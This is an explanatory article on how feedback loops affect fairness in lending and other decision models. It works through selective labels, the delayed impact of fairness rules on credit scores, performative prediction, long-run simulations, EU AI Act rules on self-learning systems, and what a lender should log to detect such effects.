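Suppose the lender records all rejected people as bad risks, and each new model correctly classifies 80% of the recorded good risks in A but only 60% in B. The recorded base rates start at 60% in A and 40% in B, fall to 48% and 24% after one generation, and to 38% and 14% after two. B's recorded rate drops from two thirds of A's to just over a third, although nobody's ability to repay has changed.

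In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied a related loop with a small language model. They trained it on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions, had it write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the cycle five times. After each round, they tested whether the model could pick the right profession for real people from two options. They compared its true positive rates for men and women in each profession and combined the differences into one score, where 0 means parity.

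| Generation | Gap score, continuing real openings | Accuracy | Gap score, writing from three real examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real biographies only | 13.2 | 80% | 13.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 81% | 16.4 | 79% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 80% | 18.8 | 79% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 80% | 15.6 | 78% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 82% | 13.9 | 77% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 77% | 13.5 | 72% |

The gap score ended nearly 50% higher when the model continued the openings of real biographies. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the score rose for two generations and then fell almost to its starting level. Accuracy dropped by 8 points over the same period, so the later fall in the score is not clearly an improvement.

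Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness gets worse before standard quality measures show serious damage. The first generation with continued openings supports this, since the gap score grew while results on a general knowledge test hardly changed. But the score on that test had fallen from 42% to 34% by the fourth generation, when the largest increase in the gap appeared. The other standard measure, how well the model predicts text, improved throughout, but the researchers computed it on each generation's own training data. The experiment used biographies and a model with half a billion parameters, so its figures can't be applied to a lender's decisions.

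### The EU's rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act addresses such loops. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market or enter service. Developers must remove or minimize the risk that biased outputs will shape the data the system later receives. They must also address any remaining loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

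The rule does not yet apply. The Act's original date for most high-risk systems was August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. That regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new dates, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, are December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists credit scoring and employment screening among the Annex III uses, so the lender would have until December 2027.

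Paragraph 4 sets no limit on the size of a loop's effect and prescribes no test. It also doesn't specify whether a model that its provider retrains every few months counts as one that continues to learn. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) treats feedback loops as one source of distribution shift, a change in the data a system receives, and identifies several legal shortcomings in the Article. Technical standards could specify the details, and systems that follow them would be presumed to comply. By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had been published, and it covered quality management.

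### Checks that reveal a loop

Continued training can widen a gap between groups even when past decisions don't affect the data, so a growing gap does not prove that they do. *Time to Fake It* (2026) updated deepfake detectors on images from 11 image generators in turn. Most measures of unfairness between demographic groups got worse, while accuracy mostly held up. The new images came from new generators and did not depend on the detectors' earlier decisions.

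The lender should first trace how each case enters the training data. For each source, it should ask whether the case and its label would have been there if the decision had gone the other way. It should also mark every label as observed, imputed or copied from a decision. Finally, it should keep a test set with only observed outcomes, drawn from a sample that includes people the model would have rejected.

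The lender can locate the feedback loop by tracking applicants, loans, and loans to each type of applicant over time. B makes up 20% of the lender's applicants and receives 16% of its loans (88 of 536). If B's share of loans falls while its share of applicants stays the same, the lender is collecting less information about B. If B's share of applicants falls, past decisions may have discouraged people from applying, although a competitor or a change in advertising could have the same effect. The lender should also look for types of applicant, such as the self-employed in B, who keep applying but haven't received a single loan in the past year. For police, the equivalent check is to count discovered crimes per patrol instead of in total.

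Accepting some applicants at random gives more direct evidence. If the model predicts that 40% of self-employed applicants from B will repay and 67% of a random sample do, this suggests the model is wrong about people whose repayment the lender would otherwise never observe. With only six loans, the difference could easily be chance, so the lender would have to combine several months of data.

A simulation can isolate the effect of the loop. The lender takes old cases whose outcomes are all known and trains two copies of the model from the same start. One copy learns only from the cases it accepts, and the other learns from all of them. If the gap grows only in the first copy, selective labels are the cause. The lender should repeat this with several different samples of starting records, because in the urn model with equal crime rates, different starting records lead to permanently different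 results. If copies with different starting records see the same later applicants and converge when they learn from every outcome, but not when they learn only from the cases they accept, the early data are still shaping the decisions.

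## Checking whether past decisions change the people who are judged later

Selective labels limit what a lender knows about its applicants, but its decisions can also change the applicants through the individual, feature and outcome loops described earlier. When these loops are strong, the lender measures its discrimination score on a population that its earlier decisions helped shape.

### When a loan lowers the borrower's expected score

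Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled one round of this process. Each applicant has a credit score, which determines the probability p of repaying. Repayment raises the score, default lowers it, and rejection leaves it unchanged on average. For a borrower,

expected change = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

This is negative whenever

p < loss ÷ (gain + loss)

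Liu and colleagues used a gain of 75 points when a borrower repays and a loss of 150 when the borrower defaults. If p is the chance of repaying, the expected change is 225p − 150, so a loan lowers the expected score of anyone whose chance is below two thirds. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying loses 15 points on average, despite being more likely to repay than not.

The lender's break-even point has the same form, and is 80% when a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. Liu and colleagues assume that the lender is at least as strict as the borrower's interests require, because the lender risks the whole sum lent and earns only interest. Under that assumption, lending purely for profit never lowers a group's average score, though it may leave the average unchanged if the lender lends to nobody in the group.

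### How a fairness rule can help or harm

The evenly spread probabilities used earlier for the trade-off curve show the possible effects. In group B, p runs from 0 to 0.8. If the lender accepts the safest share a of the group, their average p is 0.8 − 0.4a, so each borrower's score changes by 30 − 90a points on average. Across the whole group, including the people the lender rejects, the average change is

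30a − 90a²

Liu and colleagues call this kind of curve an outcome curve. It rises until the lender accepts one sixth of B, then falls to zero at one third and is negative after that. The table shows where three lending rules are on the curve. Under each rule, the lender earns as much as the rule's limits allow.

| Cost of a default, in repaid loans | Rule | Loans to B | Average change per borrower | Average change across B |
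|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Profit only | 33 | +15 | +2.5 |
| 2 | Equal opportunity | 65 | +1 | +0.3 |
| 2 | Statistical parity | 73 | −3 | −1.1 |
| 4 | Profit only | 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 | Equal opportunity | 36 | +14 | +2.5 |
| 4 | Statistical parity | 40 | +12 | +2.4 |

When a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, lending only for profit gives group B the largest possible gain. Equal opportunity nearly cancels that gain, and statistical parity turns it into a loss. When a default costs four times as much, a lender seeking only profit rejects everyone in B, and both fairness rules help the group.

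Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can improve, preserve or lower the protected group's average score, and that neither is always better than the other. Harm is more likely when the protected group, B, is small, because rejecting people from a large group A is expensive and the lender therefore matches the rates mostly by lending more to B.

Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the protected group, B. Suppose 30 of 100 people in B have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 70 have a 2% chance. In A, 60 of 100 have an 85% chance and the other 40 have a 60% chance. If the lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, it accepts 30% of B and 60% of A. It therefore accepts 95% of the people in B who are expected to repay, but only 68% of those in A. The cheapest way for the lender to equalise these last two percentages is to reject eight or nine of the 30 safest people in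 B.

The team then applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, treating Black people as 18% of the population and white people as 82%. When a default cost four times what a repaid loan earned, statistical parity lowered the Black group's expected average score, while equal opportunity and profit-only lending did not and had similar effects. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three rules lowered it. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the team assumed the changes of 75 and 150 points. At the four-to-one cost ratio, parity harms the protected group in these data but helps it in the table above, so a lender can't infer the effect from its costs alone.

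Measurement error strengthens the case for fairness rules. If the lender underestimates how well people in B repay, it lends them too little under every rule, and a rule that increases lending is less likely to raise it too far. Liu and colleagues also describe a more direct approach, in which the lender maximises the expected gain in B's scores while keeping lost profit within a fixed limit. In the example, the lender would accept one sixth of B if that limit allowed. This approach requires a good model of how loans affect borrowers, which the lender may not have.

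### When each model creates its own population

A lender that retrains after every round faces this problem each time. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a general framework for it. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome, as when a borrower predicted to default is charged a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Each model therefore shapes the population it is used on, and its performative risk is its average error on that population.

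A performatively stable model is the best one for the population it induces, so retraining on that population would return the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. The two can differ, as a lending version of the researchers' coin-flip example shows.

Suppose half of all applicants have steady jobs. A model predicts that 50% + θ of them will repay and that 50% − θ of the others will. Applicants who are predicted to be more likely to repay get lower interest rates, which make repayment easier, so the true repayment rates are 70% + 0.1θ for those with steady jobs and 30% − 0.1θ for the others.

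1. The first model learns from data collected before any predictions and uses θ = 20%, so it predicts 70% and 30%.
2. Once the lender acts on it, the true rates become 72% and 28%.
3. The retrained model predicts 72% and 28%, and the true rates move to 72.2% and 27.8%.
4. Further retraining settles at θ = 20% ÷ 0.9, or about 22.2%, which is the stable model.

The optimal model has θ = 20% ÷ 0.8 = 25%. It predicts that 75% of people with steady jobs will repay, but only 72.5% do. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.2000 against 0.2006), because it pushes repayment rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Its low error therefore comes partly from making people without steady jobs less likely to repay. If 60% of A and 40% of B have steady jobs, the difference in base rates grows from 8 percentage points before any predictions to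 8.9 under the stable model and 9 under the optimal one.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

where ε is how strongly the population reacts to a change in the model, γ is how sharply the training error curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In an extreme case, everyone repays if the model predicts less than a 50% chance of repayment, and nobody repays otherwise. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting 0% and 100%.

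*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier versions of the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to optimal when the population reacts weakly, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that they can be far from optimal and develops methods that minimise performative risk directly. Neither stability nor low performative risk involves comparing groups, so a lender's model could stop changing and still leave a large gap between them.

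The framework also assumes that the same model always induces the same population, no matter when the lender uses it. But debts and defaults can last for years, so a lender that returned to an old model might face different applicants than it did the first time.

A person's features can change without any change in their likely outcome. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adjusted features such as their number of open credit lines to look safer, with no effect on whether they would default. A rise in B's average score could mean that its members have become safer borrowers or only that they have learned how to raise their scores.

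### Simulating many rounds

Formulas for one round or for a stable point leave out much of what happens in between. Google's *ML-fairness-gym* is a set of components for simulating decisions and their effects over time. In *Fairness is not Static* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues used it to simulate systems that researchers had studied with simpler methods, and argued that simulation should become a standard tool for studying such effects. Their study is one of several showing that a rule enforced in every round may fail over the whole period.

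As shown earlier, acceptance rates can be equal across groups in each period but differ overall, and past lending can cause this. Suppose the lender accepts 80% of good risks in both groups in the first year and, after tightening its standards, 40% in both groups in the second. Group A has 400 good risks each year. Group B has 20 in the first year and 60 in the second, because early loans helped its members. Over the two years, the lender accepts 60% of A's good risks (480 of 800) and 50% of B's (40 of 80). The equal opportunity gap is 0 in each year and 10 percentage points overall.

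How people respond to a decision can reverse its effect. In 2020, Xueru Zhang and colleagues compared a "leg-up" effect, in which acceptance helps people become better qualified, with a "lack of motivation" effect, in which people who expect acceptance make less effort. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, they found that fairness constraints help only when the leg-up effect is stronger. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate applicants who stop applying after repeated unjust denials or after seeing what happens to their peers. A gap between groups could then shrink because the people with the strongest grievance have stopped applying.

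### Comparing policies after deployment

The trade-off curve shows how much a lender must give up for a smaller gap among its present applicants. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked whether that trade-off survives once each policy has changed the population. They take the policies on the curve, let each one act for one round, and judge it on the applicants it produces. Each policy minimises

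(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

where the fairness weight λ runs from 0 to 1. After deployment, a higher weight dominates a lower one if it is at least as good for both the lender and fairness, and strictly better for one of them. Choosing the lower weight would then have been a mistake from both points of view.

The results depend on how the lender defines unfairness. The egalitarian definition uses the difference between the two groups' losses, while the Rawlsian definition uses the loss of the worse-off group. If every rejection counts as the same loss to the applicant, a group's loss is its rejection rate, and the egalitarian definition becomes the statistical parity gap. When B is worse off, a lender can reduce that gap by rejecting more people from A, but this does not improve the Rawlsian score.

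The main theorem assumes that accepting people from B at the lender's break-even point leaves them, on average, in a state that costs the lender less in the next round than rejecting them would. Under the Rawlsian definition, every sufficiently small fairness weight is then dominated by a larger one.

Suppose a default costs a lender five times what a repaid loan earns. The lender then expects to break even on a first loan to an applicant with a 5/6 (83%) chance of repaying. If the borrower repays, the chance of repaying the next loan rises to 90%, and the lender expects that loan to earn 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 times the profit on a repaid loan. If the borrower defaults, the lender refuses further loans and loses nothing more. The expected gain from the second round is therefore 5/6 × 0.4 = 0.33 times that profit, while rejecting the applicant at the start would have earned nothing.

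Fairness also holds in this case. Some newly accepted people default, fall below the threshold and are rejected in the next round, but they would have been rejected anyway. When only the rejection of good risks counts as a loss, the theorem also requires that rejection not damage people's prospects more than default does.

The egalitarian definition requires two more conditions. First, the lender's gain from B must outweigh its loss from A, because a higher fairness weight can raise A's threshold and turn away people from A who would have become more profitable. Second, the policy must not help B so much that B is better off than A after the round.

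### What happened with US credit scores

Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the credit data that Liu and colleagues had used, in which 88% of applicants were white and 12% were Black. They simulated 500,000 applicants and tried 200 fairness weights. A default cost five times what a repaid loan earned and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points. A rejection lowered the applicant's score by 50 points. The table gives the results under the Rawlsian definition for three sizes of gain.

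| Points gained by repaying | Weights dominated after deployment | Threshold for Black applicants at the upper end of that range |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | All below about 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | All below about 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | All below about 0.27 | About 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655. The threshold for white applicants didn't change over these ranges. The more repayment improved a borrower's score, the further the lender could lower the threshold for Black applicants before the trade-off reappeared.

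With a gain of 75 points, however, the egalitarian definition raised the threshold for white applicants from around 600 to 700 as the weight on fairness approached 0.4. White applicants were the large majority, so the lost business with them outweighed the gain from Black applicants. The lender's later loss was therefore lowest with no weight on fairness.

The comparison scores each policy only on the later population, so it makes fairer policies look better than they would if it also counted the lender's first-round losses. This omission hardly matters for loans near the break-even point, which cost the lender almost nothing, but it matters more when a threshold has fallen by 100 points.

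### When accuracy rises because applicants do worse

The lender's gain does not show that borrowers gained. In the calculation above, the lender counted only profits and losses on loans. If it counts accuracy instead, it also records an error whenever it rejects someone who would have repaid, so it can benefit from defaults.

Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and that repaying leaves this chance unchanged but defaulting lowers it to 20%. If the lender rejects the applicant, its decision next year will again have a 50% chance of being right. If it lends, the applicant has a 50% chance of defaulting. The lender can then reject the applicant next year with an 80% chance of being right, compared with 50% if the applicant had repaid. Lending therefore raises the lender's expected accuracy next year from 50% to 65%, entirely because a default makes the applicant less likely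 to repay in future.

Valdrighi and colleagues reproduced this with the credit data by assuming that scores could only fall, and only after a default. As the fairness weight rose, Black applicants became less likely to repay, and the lender's accuracy improved. Small fairness weights were therefore dominated when the lender counted accuracy. When it counted only the results of its loans, no policy had a lower loss than the one with no fairness weight, and no policy was dominated. A lender that monitors only accuracy and acceptance rates would see both improve while its borrowers' prospects got worse.

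A measure based on wrongly rejected good risks can mislead in the same way. If rejection damages people's prospects badly enough, fewer of them are good risks in the next round, so there are fewer wrongful rejections to count.

Lowering a threshold doesn't have to harm borrowers, though. With Liu and colleagues' numbers, a loan raises the expected score of anyone with more than a 67% chance of repaying. A lender that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at 83%. A loan to someone between 67% and 83% therefore loses the lender money at first but raises the borrower's score on average.

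### The price of fairness in the short and long term

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, call such applicants "investment candidates" and ask what a lender gains by accepting them repeatedly. With a break-even point of 80%, their categories look like this:

| Chance of repaying | Lender's expected result | Borrower's expected score | Category |
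|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | Profit | Rises | Profitable and improving |
| 67% to 80% | Loss | Rises | Investment candidates |
| Below 67% | Loss | Falls | Unprofitable and degrading |

A fourth category, "extractive candidates", contains people whose loans are profitable for the lender but lower their own expected scores. It is empty when the lender is stricter than the borrower's interests require. If a lender charged enough interest to break even at 50%, everyone between 50% and 67% would be in this category.

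Fairness here means keeping the difference between the groups' average scores after the round within a tolerance. The price of fairness is the share of the maximum profit that the lender gives up to do this. In a single round, the worst-case price approaches 100% as the tolerance approaches zero. This can happen even when the two groups start with almost identical scores. The proof uses specially constructed populations, so it doesn't show how much profit a typical lender would give up.

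Over many rounds, the price can become small. If the lender keeps accepting everyone in the first two rows of the table, their scores tend to rise until they reach the maximum. The lender then bears the early losses only once and keeps profiting from safe borrowers. In Jabbari and Wang's simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, this investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than policies that maximised immediate profit or limited the gap in every round. They ran this simulation only on synthetic data and used the US credit scores for single rounds.

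The proofs require strong assumptions. One version assumes that applicants in the first two rows almost never default and that each success cuts the remaining risk of failure by at least two thirds. Another drops these conditions but lets the lender make several loans to each person before it updates the score. Both versions permanently exclude people in the last row, and the tolerance must be wide enough to allow for them. The small loss from imposing fairness therefore applies to a fairness goal that does nothing for the people least likely to repay.

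The lender also has to wait for its return. Suppose it breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying and lends to someone with a 70% chance. Its expected loss is half of what a repaid loan earns. If repaying raises that borrower's chance to 85%, each later loan earns, on average, a quarter of what a repaid loan earns. Only 70% of these borrowers repay the first loan, so the lender needs to make about three later loans to each of them to recover its loss, and it can't recover it if they borrow from a competitor instead.

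### Gaps between groups that start equal

The studies so far begin with groups that already differ. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a gap can arise between identical groups under fair rules. Two groups of equal size compete for a limited number of college places, and each person is either a "high type" or a "low type". High types have priority, and the college admits the same share of each type from both groups, so admissions satisfy equalized odds. Everyone who attends has the same chance of being a high type in the next generation.

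If college has places for 30% of the population and succeeds 90% of the time, both groups settle at 27% high types in the long run, but chance keeps creating gaps between them. With places for 10% of the population, the largest gap over 100 generations averaged about 10 percentage points for groups of 100 people. In groups of about 10 people, nearly all the high types could end up in one group. The gap almost vanished in very large groups.

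Such gaps fade slowly when success passes reliably from one generation to the next. Near the long-run level, the model's equations imply that a gap halves in about five generations if college succeeds 90% of the time, and in about 48 generations if it succeeds 99% of the time.

A small advantage for the leading group makes the gap permanent. Pokharel and colleagues suppose that people who don't get a college place still benefit from belonging to the group with more high types, for example through contacts who help them find jobs. In their example, raising the chance of being a high type by 3 percentage points was enough to create a lasting gap. With the same number of places, an advantage of 15 points would leave the trailing group with no high types. In a richer simulation with a continuous range of abilities, the leading group took about 60% of the places when it had an average boost of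 0.06 standard deviations.

College places are scarcer than loans, so these figures don't apply directly to lending. But they affect how an auditor should read a score. The equal opportunity gap would be 0 in every generation, even as the acceptance rates drifted apart. And a gap between groups that began by chance could persist as a real difference in qualifications, so showing that it was once within the margin of error would not prove it is harmless now.

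### What the models assume

Most of these conclusions depend on a few numbers that nobody has measured for the lender's own customers. If repayment raises a score by 50 points instead of 75, a loan lowers the expected score of anyone with less than a 75% chance of repaying, not 67%. The effect of rejection matters even more. Liu and colleagues assume that it leaves scores unchanged, whereas Valdrighi and colleagues subtract 50 points in their main experiments. Under the second assumption, a borrower is better off with a loan whenever

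225p − 150 > −50

or p is above 44%. Lending to someone with a 55% chance of repaying is then harmful compared with the person's present score, but helpful compared with rejection.

A credit score is also a narrow measure of welfare. In the earlier table, statistical parity lowered B's average score when a default cost twice what a repaid loan earned, but it gave the group 73 loans instead of 33. Some of the extra loans may have paid for a car or a medical bill, while others may have left debts that hurt more than the score suggests. *Simulating Eutopia*, a 2026 paper on lending and wealth, criticizes most research on long-term fairness for measuring gaps in immediate predictions instead of how people fare afterwards.

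Finally, the models include only one lender. A person it rejects may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, so the effect of rejection depends on what competitors offer. A regional recession could also change everyone's scores by more than the lender's decisions do. Liu and colleagues studied a single round partly because such background changes may matter more than the lender's decisions over longer periods.

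### What to log, and how to use it

To see whether its decisions change applicants, the lender needs more than the decision log described earlier. It should add:

- a code that links all applications from the same person
- the person's credit score at the decision and again at fixed dates afterwards, for rejected applicants as well as accepted ones
- the size of the loan and the interest rate, since these affect repayment
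- the probability with which the lender accepted the person, if it accepts some applicants at random
- the number of new, returning and lost applicants in each group
- loans from other lenders, where a credit bureau can supply them, and local economic conditions

Comparing the later scores of applicants who were just above and just below the threshold gives an estimate of a loan's effect at that threshold, because their prospects were nearly the same before the decision. Accepting some applicants at random gives the same kind of evidence further below the threshold. Comparing all accepted people with all rejected ones would be misleading, since the two groups differed from the start. Following only people who apply again would also bias the results, because those who have recovered from a rejection may be more likely to return.

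These effects are hard to measure in small groups. In the earlier example, statistical parity gives 40 people in B a loan and raises their scores by 12 points on average. But each borrower's score either rises by 75 points or falls by 150, so the standard deviation is about 100. The lender would need about 560 such borrowers, and so about 14,000 applicants, for an 80% chance of detecting the average gain.

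The lender can also use its log to estimate the effects of a policy it hasn't tried. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that do this with importance sampling, which reweights past cases to resemble the new policy's decisions. If the old policy accepted 20% of some type of applicant at random and the new one would accept 60%, each accepted person of that type counts three times. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that keeps the probability of returning a model with an unfair long-term effect below a limit the user chooses.

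For a model that updates online, the lender must also separate its own influence from ordinary drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) is about detecting drift that a model's own predictions cause in a data stream. The lender could test for this drift directly by randomly assigning applicants to two model versions over the same period. If the two groups later differ by more than chance, the decisions are a likely cause, because both groups lived through the same economic changes.

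### Evidence from observed behaviour

The lending studies above assume how people change, even when they start from real credit scores. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) uses three educational datasets that record how students actually progressed. It examines a common fairness remedy, which removes information about group membership from a model of student learning. The altered models predicted almost no gap between groups where the records showed one.

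If a tutoring program used these predictions to offer help to students with a low predicted chance of success, students in the group that is behind would get less help than they would if the predictions were accurate, because the model overestimates their chance of success. The study shows that the predictions were wrong, but it didn't follow students using such a program and only simulated the effect on learning. In the simulation, the program's goal and the amount of help available mattered more than whether the model contained group information.

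Hounzinhin and colleagues also tested minimum levels of knowledge for each group to guard against "levelling down", which they define as narrowing a gap while at least one group's average outcome falls. A lender could check for this by reporting each group's average later credit score next to the gap, and counting a smaller gap as an improvement only if neither average has fallen.
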